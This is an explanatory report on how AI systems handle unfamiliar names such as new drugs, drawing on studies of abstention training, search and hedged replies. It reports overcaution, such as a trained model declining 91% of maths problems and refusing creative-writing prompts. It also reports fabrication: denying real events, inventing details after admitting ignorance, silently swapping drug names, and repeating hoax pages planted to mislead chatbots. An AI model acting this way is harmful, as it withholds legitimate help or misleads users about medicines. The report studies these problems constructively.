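| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
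| Sort-and-train, in the style of R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way score | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The sort-and-train model and the model with the three-way score abstained about equally often, but the second gave far more right answers. Its right answers were only about one percentage point below the released model's, while its wrong answers fell by more than half. This is the best evidence that training can make abstention selective. Right answers dropped more for Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

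A developer can adjust a model's caution by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when confidence exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which set the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. On questions that came with search results, the models abstained 15%, 24% and 34% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then to 16%, but the last step also reduced right answers by 6 percentage points.

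They also tried combining the reward with sorting, by giving a full point for abstaining on any question the model had failed 256 times in a row before training. This made the results slightly worse, probably because the list of failed questions stayed fixed while the model's abilities changed during training.

Other researchers have had trouble with the same three-way score. *KARL* (2026) reports that the score can make a model abstain too much early in training and never recover. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining scores above average. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have answered it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai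 and colleagues recommend.

The danger is probably greatest when a model fails most of its training questions. Training only on new and obscure drugs would create that situation, so the training set also needs plenty of well-known drugs like ampicillin. Developers can also change the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of AI agents that search, sets the reward for abstaining at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, so abstaining earns little on questions the model can answer. The reward also drops when the model refuses more often than expected across a batch of questions.

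### From one kind of name to another

No developer can train on every unfamiliar name, so hedging has to carry over to names and subjects outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does. Their models declined 96% to 99% of questions about made-up concepts, compared with 1% to 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the test had no matching questions about real concepts, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. TruthRL's training carried over to three new sets of questions, which is stronger evidence because the number of right answers shows whether the model still answers what it knows.

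Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, make the strongest case against easy transfer. They divided the wrong answers of Meta's Llama 3 8B into two kinds. Some came from an association with the name, such as the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which many documents mention alongside him. Others had little to do with the name, such as a guess at the birthplace of somebody the model knew nothing about. They distinguished the two by blocking the flow of information from the name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed.

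They then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unconnected guesses and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unconnected guesses, 28% of those that had led to errors by association, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly before. The training therefore hadn't helped the model distinguish errors by association from correct answers. When it was trained on those errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that had led to them.

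This is fairly good news for most unfamiliar names. For the least-read subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of the model's answers were unconnected guesses and 1% were errors by association. Drug names may be an exception. If the ending -cillin leads a model to give dimicillin another penicillin's dose, the error may resemble ordinary recall and training may miss it. Cheang and colleagues didn't test coined names with real endings, so this is a guess.

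A model can also be more cautious about some subjects than others. Gemma-4-12B refused questions about people but not cities, and GPT-4o was more careful with medicines than with bacteria. Nobody seems to have trained a model to hedge on people or places and then measured whether it also hedges on new drugs or phones. Until someone does, a developer would be wise to include drugs, devices and software in the training set.

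### New phrasings

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, apparently because it had learned to treat the instruction as the signal to abstain. They advise developers to keep the instruction in the system prompt.

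R-Tuning has a similar weakness, because the model expresses doubt only in reply to a fixed follow-up question about whether it is sure. A patient asking about a drug's dose won't add that question, though the developer's software could add it without the patient seeing it.

Becker and colleagues' training did better in this respect. Its examples were ordinary requests that volunteers had written for an assistant, and the refusals carried over to quite different kinds of test questions. TruthRL also cut wrong answers from 40% to 17% on questions that offer two candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger. The sort-and-train model got 44% of these wrong.

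None of these studies, however, tested the same unknown name with several kinds of question. A model that hedges on "What is the usual adult dose of dimicillin?" may not hedge on "I've missed two dimicillin tablets, should I double the next one?" The second question assumes the drug exists, and models fabricated more in response to such questions in the tests of invented names. Training examples should include both kinds of question.

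### The price in needless hedging

Ordinary fine-tuning with refusals can make a model decline questions it could previously answer. Wei and colleagues tested their trained models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with rare facts. The released Llama model solved 83% of them. The sort-and-train version declined 91% and solved 2%, while the version trained with the three-way score declined 3% and solved 85%. The sort-and-train version seems to have learned to answer "I don't know" to anything unlike its training questions.

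Becker and colleagues report results that are less dramatic but more typical of what a developer might face. They tested their method on a balanced set of questions about real and made-up concepts. After training, the model declined 66% of the questions about made-up concepts, up from 44%. Their figures imply that it also declined 27% of the questions about real concepts, up from 12%. The selectivity score d′ was about 1.0 both before and after, so on this test the model became more cautious without getting better at telling real concepts from invented ones. Some of the extra refusals on real concepts may have been justified, since a model with 4 billion weights won't know all of them.

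It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions. Most of those prompts asked for creative writing, which doesn't depend on knowing particular facts, so refusing them was over-hedging.

*GRAIT* (2025) explains how this happens. Each "I don't know" in the training set makes the model more likely to give that reply to other questions it can't answer, as intended, but also to questions it can. This unwanted effect should be larger when the known and unknown questions look alike to the model. Training it to say "I don't know" about an obscure penicillin may therefore be risky, because the drug so closely resembles ampicillin. Pairing each such example with a plain answer about a familiar drug of the same class is a better precaution than leaving these drugs out, since they are the cases where users most need a hedge.

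The order of training can matter too. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared doing this before and after training them to admit ignorance. Models that had the safety training first ended up giving substantially fewer correct answers, while models that had it second kept their accuracy and still learned both kinds of refusal.

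### Whether invented names teach false denial

Invented names are a convenient source of training examples for hedging, because developers can generate as many as they need. But a model trained to reply "there is no such drug" when asked about the invented name dimicillin might give the same reply about a drug approved last month. No study seems to have tested this directly.

If models copy the replies they saw in training for unfamiliar questions, as Kang and colleagues found, then a model trained to say that invented names don't exist should say the same of real names that are equally unfamiliar. Their finding is the best reason to expect this, but their labels read only "I don't know", so they didn't observe any denials.

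The nearest experiment is somewhat reassuring about familiar things. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on confident documents about things that don't exist. The researchers then measured the probability the models gave to various things, such as rivers and minerals, being real. For real things, the average stayed between 0.946 and 0.963 in every model. The gap between real and invented things shrank from 0.938 to 0.620, because the models rated invented things as more likely to be real after the training. But the documents taught models to believe in invented things, not to deny them, and the real examples were evidently ones the models already recognised, so the result gives no assurance about post-cutoff names.

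Rewards can also teach a model to deny that unfamiliar drugs exist. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for correctly saying that an invented drug doesn't exist, 0 for saying it doesn't recognise the name, and −*c* for denying a real drug. The model can't tell new drugs from invented ones, so it has to treat all unfamiliar names alike. If a share *q* of them is invented, denial scores *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) on average, which beats a hedge whenever *q* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), the same threshold as before. With *c* = 1, denial scores higher once more than half the unfamiliar names in training are invented. If all of them are, it scores higher whatever the penalty. The simplest fix is to give a denial no more points than a hedge when the name is invented, so that denial never scores higher than hedging and scores lower on every real drug.

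In supervised fine-tuning, the equivalent is to write the same reply for invented names and real unfamiliar ones, saying that the name could be a new drug or a misspelling. A developer can also replace some of the invented names with real drugs approved after the model's training data ends, since there are usually some by the time fine-tuning takes place. Some of these drugs could go into the training set with hedged replies, and the developer could use the rest to test whether the model denies that they exist.

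## Whether looking the name up solves the problem

Training can teach a model to hedge about Utebzi, but a patient who asks for the dose still needs an answer. If the FDA approved the drug after the model's knowledge cutoff, the approved dose has to come from outside the model, for example from a search. Search can also help with invented names, as Jung and Gonen noticed, because an empty result can prompt an assistant to decline to answer.

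*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured how much search helps with facts that no model could have learned. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. Each model could search up to twice per question. Every answer given without a search was wrong. After one search, the models were right 67% to 84% of the time. Across all the questions, no model got more than 71% right.

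### Deciding to search

On January 3, 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro. It used the free, default versions of the first three, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT and Perplexity got it wrong, while Claude and Gemini did not. Perplexity replied that there had been no such invasion and that claims of one probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

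*Wired* blamed the errors on the models' training cutoffs. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in *Columbia Journalism Review*. ChatGPT searched and answered correctly when the center asked again on January 5. That was probably too soon for retraining, so the center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Automated routing systems make these decisions from signals in the prompt and its context, and companies don't disclose how the systems work. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so it used less computation on the answer.

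One repeated question can't show how often this happens, and by January 5 there was far more news coverage to find. But Perplexity's explanation is worrying for new names, because a system that spends less effort on questions that look suspicious may be less likely to check a true but surprising report properly.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested the decision to search on a larger scale, with 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, and 200 about well-known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. They searched for 98% to 99% of the news questions that contained a time cue and 77% to 82% of those that didn't. For Mistral Small, the rates were 34% with a time cue and 2% without one.

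Mistral Small's results also show that a model can hedge without searching. It didn't search on 152 of the news questions, and on 90 of those it chose the option "Not enough information to answer", although its instructions allowed it to search for current information and for obscure, unfamiliar facts. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. A developer who trains a model to hedge on unfamiliar names therefore can't assume that it will also look them up.

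AI assistants differ widely in how often they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions of o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had searched on 634 of the prompts, raised its count only from 140 to 169. In logs of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers also found that health questions, the category that includes questions about new drugs, led to a search less often than travel questions.

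### What an empty result shows

How much an empty result reveals depends on how reliably the search would have found a real drug. Suppose half of the unfamiliar drug names that users type belong to real new drugs and half are invented or misspelled. Suppose also that a search finds 95% of the real ones and, correctly, none of the others. After an empty result, the chance that the drug is real is

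(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.8%

If the search finds only 60% of the real drugs, an assistant that denied a drug's existence whenever the search found nothing would be wrong 29% of the time (0.2 / 0.7).

A search can miss a real drug for several reasons. The drug may be only days old. It may be sold only in countries whose language the search handles badly, and Jung and Gonen expect searches in languages other than English to miss more real things. The assistant may also write a poor query. In Kale's study, two annotators examined cases where a model had searched and still answered wrongly. On the up-to-date questions, they attributed 39% to 47% of each model's failures to the query, which might leave out an important name or condition. Before accepting an empty result, an assistant should therefore search for the exact name alone and then for likely spellings.

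A regulator's register gives stronger evidence than the open web because the regulator intends it to be complete. If a full and current register of American medicines doesn't contain dimicillin, the assistant can say that the drug isn't on it, but the drug could still be on sale in another country.

### Pages about a different product

When a search engine has no exact match for a name, it often returns the closest matches it has. A search for dimicillin could bring up pages about real penicillins, with exact doses from reputable sources. If the assistant copies one of those doses, the user gets a wrong answer with a genuine citation. Bing Chat apparently made this kind of mistake in its answer about unreleased processors.

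Search results can also make models less likely to abstain when a question can't be answered. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned unknown facts, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. With search, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate of abstaining on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

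The researchers say this happens because web pages mostly record what is known. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when every document indicated that there was none. The rates may differ for unfamiliar names, but the imbalance is probably at least as bad, since people rarely publish pages to say that a drug doesn't exist.

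Across six models, telling the model that it could abstain raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by 1.5 percentage points.

Even when a search finds the right product, the model may add details from memory. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and compared them with the pages the assistants had found. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of those pages. ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. An assistant might find a news story about a new penicillin's approval and fill in the dose of an older penicillin. Software could prevent some of these errors by accepting a dose only if it appears on a page that also contains the exact drug name.

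### When the pages themselves are false

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted without peer review). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the preprints and stated in at least one that the whole paper was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that described symptoms without naming the condition.

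The chatbots gave these answers within months, so they may have found the pages by searching, but they could also have learned the name in training. In a later hoax, search was more clearly the source. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Claude wasn't fooled, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours, according to Futurism, which is far too soon for them to have learned it in training.

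Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had searched for the topic before, which made it easy for one page to dominate the results. Searches for new and invented names are vulnerable in the same way. A false page about dimicillin might be the only page that gives a dose, whereas one about ampicillin would compete with thousands of accurate pages. When a name has so few pages, an assistant should look for confirmation from a regulator or the manufacturer before repeating a figure.

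### Assistants that can't search

Developers who build products on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can use those companies' search tools, but they have to include the tool in each request, as Kale did for the tests. Without it, the model relies on what it learned in training. Jung and Gonen add that privacy, security and limited resources rule out web search in many settings, which tend to be high-stakes ones such as healthcare and national security.

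When Pathirage and Srijomkwan removed the search tools, their five models abstained on 43% to 77% of the news questions and on at most 0.5% of the questions about well-known facts. The models were fairly selective, but every question included an option to abstain, and many contained a date. A nurse's question about an unfamiliar tablet would usually include neither.

A hospital can keep a drug reference on its own network and have software look up each drug name there before the model answers. Patients' questions then stay inside the hospital, and outsiders can't plant pages in the reference. Kale recommends this kind of separate retrieval system for medical and legal work, where staff need to control the sources and check them afterwards. The hospital still has to keep the reference up to date.

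### Writing new facts into the system prompt

A developer can also put new facts directly into the system prompt. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who follows changes to Claude's instructions, quotes an example from the prompt for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic released two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026, suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. These events came after Opus 5's training data ended, so without this information in its prompt, the model could have denied that the suspension happened or even that the two models existed.

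The notice includes the dates, a link to Anthropic's statement and an instruction for Claude to confirm the events if asked. Because "things may have developed since this notice", Claude should search for newer information if it can and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website.

The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025. Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that without this line the model would deny it, because its knowledge ended too early and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

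Putting new facts in the prompt works well for a few facts that many people will ask about, but somebody has to notice each gap, write the text and later update or remove it. A hospital could list the FDA's 84 approvals over eighteen months in about 4,200 words, using 50 words for each. A general assistant would also need every new phone, software version and company, and the model would have to process the whole list in every conversation. Even for Anthropic's own products, Anthropic tells Claude that it knows nothing beyond what the prompt contains and that those details may have changed.

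The added facts also don't reach the API, as Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms. Someone who asks Opus 5 about the suspension through another company's product may therefore still get a denial, unless that company has written its own notice.

### Searching every time or only when unsure

A strict rule to search, like the one in OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-5.2, costs little per question. OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per 1,000 searches when Kale tested their models, and the average cost was about one cent per question. Processing the text of the search results adds to the cost. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* combined these costs into one measure and found that the average cost of a correct response doubled with search. A correct response from o4-mini-deep-research, a model built for long investigations, cost on average more than 200 times as much as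 one from GPT-4o-mini without search.

The delay depends on how many searches an assistant makes and whether it runs them at the same time. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT averaged 3.1 searches for each prompt that led to any, and Grok averaged 4.6. Both often ran several at once. Claude averaged 1.8 but ran them one after another, so each search added to the wait.

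To compare the effects on accuracy, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs and scored each description's factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the models, with the share of entities each one searched for in brackets.

| Model | Never searched | Always searched | Decided for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
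|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

For all seven models, always searching did at least as well as letting the model decide whether to search. But with GPT-OSS-120B, searching worsened 48 of the 150 entity descriptions that the model had written well from memory. It improved 154 of the other 350. The hindsight column is somewhat too optimistic because it uses the better of two answers after both have been scored, which lets luck raise the result.

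On average, GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from searching, presumably because its training already covered most of these entities. A search is still worth doing for a drug approved after its cutoff, because the model has no good answer that the search could make worse.

A model that searches only when unsure needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty, and its stated confidence may not be reliable. Kale found that making search available widened the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on each open model's activations to predict whether the model needed help. When they limited searches to 40% of the entities, four models scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher with the classifier choosing which entities to search for than with a baseline that kept each model's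 first searches until the allowance ran out. That baseline was easy to beat, but the result supports Brzezinka's suggestion that a familiarity probe could send unfamiliar names to a search tool.

If software runs the search, the model doesn't have to decide whether to look something up. Kale also tried a program that sent every up-to-date question to Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. Accuracy rose to 85–91%, from 61–71% when the models used their own search tools. Some of the gain may come from Google's results, but the program also never skipped a search.

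Whether an assistant should search every time depends on how familiar the names are. Suppose it gets 1,000 questions about doses, and searching for all of them costs $10. If many of the drugs are new, the searches might correct 50 wrong doses and make 5 right ones wrong, which works out to about 22 cents per net correction. If all the drugs are as well known as ampicillin, the searches might correct only 3 doses and make 5 wrong, so even free searches would leave 2 more wrong doses than not searching. For well-known drugs, the assistant should either answer from memory or check a trusted reference instead of the open web.

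A fixed rule to search is safer for new drugs and products, because a model that doesn't detect an unfamiliar name won't search for it. The rule can cover any question about a dose, price or specification, which software can recognise from the wording even when the name is unknown. According to Willison, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 also includes an instruction to try tools before asking the user for missing information. Searching first makes sense for dimicillin because it might identify a real drug. If the search finds only other penicillins, the assistant can ask the user to check the spelling on the prescription.

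## What the reply should say

If an assistant can't search, or its search finds no page about dimicillin, it can decline to give the dose the user asked for, describe what the name suggests and label that as an inference, or ask whether the name is right. Jung and Gonen saw all three in the replies they counted as abstentions, including some that split the name into familiar parts and guessed at a meaning.

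### Declining, inferring and asking

Declining to answer works best when a wrong answer could hurt somebody and a reliable source is easy to consult. Both are usually true of a drug dose. The leaflet in the box gives the dose and a pharmacist can confirm it, so the user loses little if the assistant doesn't supply a number.

Someone who has found loose tablets in a relative's bedroom and has no leaflet needs more than a bare refusal. Even without knowing the drug, the assistant can tell them that a pharmacist can often identify a tablet from its markings, and that they should call a poison centre if a child may have swallowed one. It can also warn a user with a penicillin allergy that a drug whose name ends in -cillin is usually a penicillin.

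An assistant can often answer questions about a new phone by inference from earlier models. If a user asks whether the Galaxy S27 charges wirelessly and the assistant knows of nothing later than the S26, it can reasonably answer "probably, judging by earlier models", because Samsung's main Galaxy S phones have had wireless charging for about a decade. If that is wrong, the user may have to return a charger, and the scoring rule described earlier justifies answering at modest confidence when the penalty is that small. Battery life changes from model to model, so the S26's figure isn't enough to determine the S27's. The assistant has to judge each fact separately, as it does with a drug's class and its dose.

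When an assistant labels a claim as an inference, the user may remember the claim and forget the label. A nurse who reads that similar penicillins often come in 500-milligram doses, "though I can't confirm this one", may write down 500 milligrams. If the nurse has also misread the drug's name, even a careful inference will be about the wrong drug.

Asking the user to check the name is most useful when they copied it from handwriting. A patient who misread a prescription has a real drug, and the correct spelling may be all the assistant needs to help. Checking again doesn't help a patient who copied "Utebzi" correctly from the box. The result is worse if the assistant suggests a familiar name and the patient accepts it. Real drug names can be confusingly similar. Celebrex treats arthritis pain and Celexa is an antidepressant, so an assistant that knew only one of them might "correct" the other.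 This is a minor problem with phones, because most people know which phone they own and would notice the mistake.

An assistant can combine these replies in a few sentences. For dimicillin, it could decline to give the dose, mention the likely drug class if the user has an allergy, and ask about the spelling.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, published on April 16, 2026, cover what to do about the knowledge cutoff. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, keeps most of them in shorter form and adds two rules about details Claude can't verify.

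| Situation | April 2026 (Opus 4.7) | September 2026 (Fable 5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes a claim about something after the cutoff | Avoid agreeing or denying, because Claude can't check without search | Neither confirm nor deny what Claude can't check without search |
| Claude recalls something but may be wrong | Say so unless "absolutely certain" that it is true and relevant, and mention search | Say so if not certain, and suggest search |
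| Claude can't verify a figure, name, ID or web address | No separate rule | Say so where the detail appears |
| Claude has no real basis for such a detail | No separate rule | Say it doesn't know, and don't guess |
| Mentioning the cutoff | Only if relevant to the user's message | Only when relevant |

Dropping "absolutely" was sensible. A model is rarely absolutely certain of anything, so if it followed the April wording literally, it would add a warning to nearly every answer, including one about a long-established drug such as ampicillin.

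The new rules matter more for names like dimicillin. A user who only asks for its dose hasn't made a claim for Claude to confirm or deny, so the rule about having no real basis applies.

The rule on where to put the warning is also an improvement. If an answer about a new phone contains five figures and Claude is unsure of one, the user can't tell from a general disclaimer at the end which figure to check.

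Anthropic doesn't define a "real basis". A model that infers a dose of 500 milligrams from the ending -cillin might treat the ending as a real basis, state the dose and add that it can't verify the figure. A developer could prevent this by specifying that a name's ending is a basis for naming the drug's class and for nothing more precise.

A later prompt for a different model is stricter about one kind of dose. The November 9 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of another page of published instructions, keeps the rule against confirming or denying but lacks the two September additions. Anthropic hasn't necessarily abandoned them, because its prompts differ between models.

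The stricter rule covers over-the-counter medicines for children. Claude should search for the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a dose from memory. Like a fixed rule to search, this rule doesn't depend on whether the drug seems familiar. But it applies only when the user says the medicine is for a child, and it excludes health professionals asking for work. It doesn't cover an adult asking about their own dose of dimicillin, and there is a good case for extending it to any medicine that Claude doesn't recognise.

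### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public account of how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

Any dose for dimicillin would be wrong, so the best the assistant can do is not give one. A hedged guess about wireless charging on a new phone will probably be right, which would make it better than no answer. The ranking can't settle closer cases, because OpenAI didn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. A hedged wrong answer is only slightly worse than no answer when the question is about a phone, but may be far worse when it is about a dose.

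A February 2025 revision added the rule of thumb that an assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. Under this rule, the assistant should clearly mention doubt about a dose, but it usually doesn't need to mention doubt about the month a phone went on sale.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The difference between false and unsupported matters for new names. Someone who asks about the dose of Utebzi assumes that the drug exists. A model with a 2025 cutoff may have no evidence for that assumption, but it is true, and a model that treated it as false would wrongly deny that the drug exists.

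OpenAI has also been trying to reduce hedging. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary "dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the change reflected user feedback. If users dislike long caveats, a hedge about an unknown name has to be brief and suggest a next step. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can specify the wording themselves, since OpenAI wants its models to follow developers' instructions as well as its own. For example, a pharmacy chain could require every reply about an unfamiliar drug to include its pharmacists' phone number.

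### False facts after an honest start

An assistant can admit that it doesn't know a name and still make something up in the same reply. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies in which models abstained when asked about invented names. In 23 of them (35.9%), the model added specific claims about related things. The researchers checked these claims on the web and found false or invented information in 11 of the 23 replies, or 17.2% of all 64. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 28%.

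Researchers asked Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", an invented event. Mistral 7B replied that the incident was not widely known, then described a Delta shuttle train colliding at Los Angeles airport on November 1, 2017. Qwen3 8B replied that no well-documented event seemed to have that name, then added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. The researchers marked both additions as fabricated.

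Models probably add such details because training has rewarded full answers over short ones. For drugs, even a true addition can do harm. If an assistant says it doesn't recognise dimicillin and then gives the correct dose of ampicillin, a fact-checker would find no error, but the user might take that dose of the wrong medicine. The 17.2% doesn't include cases like this. A developer should therefore check the whole reply, not just the opening sentence, for doses and other specific figures.

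A reply can also treat the name as real without giving the requested detail. If an assistant wrote that the dose of dimicillin "depends on your weight and the infection", the user would reasonably conclude that the assistant knows the drug.

### Swapping the name without saying so

In silent substitution, the model answers about a similar name without telling the user. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", an invented term, one model explained the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins involved in cell death. The explanation may have been accurate, which would make the substitution harder to notice.

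Jung and Gonen checked how much such swaps affected their results. In 3,656 fabricated replies, the model never repeated the invented name exactly. Software extracted the name the model had used and calculated its distance from the original, which is the number of letters that would have to change, adjusted for length. The distance was 0.2 or less in 1,828 replies, and in 327 of those the substituted name appeared in the researchers' collection of web documents. They inspected 97 of the 327 and judged that 54 used a variant of the same name, such as "constant flow" for "constantflow", while 29 had switched to something different. They couldn't decide on the other 14.

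These figures don't show how common silent substitution is. The researchers were mainly checking whether some of their invented terms were just respellings of real ones, and they set aside larger changes because many came from extraction errors or from models that had openly suggested another name. They would therefore have excluded a silent swap from dimicillin to ampicillin, an important kind of error for drugs, because it takes three changes in a ten-letter word, a distance of 0.3.

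The simplest precaution is for the assistant to repeat the name exactly as the user typed it. A user who typed "dimicillin" and reads "ampicillin" might notice the change. Software can also compare the drug names in the question and the reply, and withhold any dose given for a name the user didn't type. If the assistant thinks the user meant another drug, it should say so before giving any facts about that drug.

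### How people respond to hedges

The wording of a hedge affects how much people rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 404 people, who answered medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant.

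This supports "I don't recognise dimicillin" over "Dimicillin is not widely documented". The first-person version also makes clear that the gap is in the assistant's knowledge. The impersonal version could mean that doctors know little about the drug.

An exploratory analysis suggested that participants did better because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. That may be good enough for a question about a phone feature, but it is a reason to leave the number out of an answer about a dose, since some users will act on a number despite any caveat before it.

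The length of the reply may also matter. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Adding a paragraph about penicillins after "I don't recognise dimicillin" could therefore make the reader less cautious than the hedge alone would.

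Neither experiment was about unfamiliar product names, and in the first one the hedge came with an answer. Researchers don't seem to have tested how patients with a genuine new drug react to "I don't recognise it" compared with "it does not exist". Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Participants could look at a picture of a medicine box, read one of the two replies, and say whether they would take the medicine, call a pharmacist or throw it away. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other said they would stop treatment, about 200 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

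### Four replies

The replies below are for an assistant without search. They are suggestions based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested them on users.

**A new drug's dose.** A patient asks for the usual adult dose of Utebzi, and the assistant's knowledge ends in 2025.

> I don't recognise Utebzi, so I can't tell you the dose. It may be newer than my training data. The leaflet in the box or your pharmacist will have the dose. If you type in what the leaflet says, I can help you understand it.

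The assistant can truthfully say "I don't recognise Utebzi" whether the drug is new, rare, misspelled or invented. It would need a complete and current list of medicines to say "Utebzi does not exist", and it doesn't have one. That statement would also be false, because Utebzi does exist.

Several milder phrases have similar problems. "I can't find any record of it" implies the assistant has searched. "It isn't a recognised medicine" is still a claim about the drug. "I'm not sure it exists" is accurate but could lead a patient to doubt a pharmacist who is right.

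The reply mentions the training data as a likely explanation and uses "may" because there could be others. It doesn't describe any other antibiotic. It offers to help with the leaflet so that the patient can continue, since the assistant can explain a text it is given without having learned about the drug.

In 2025, a user asks whether a Ryzen 9 9950X3D will work in the motherboard they bought for a 7950X3D. The assistant's knowledge ends in 2023.

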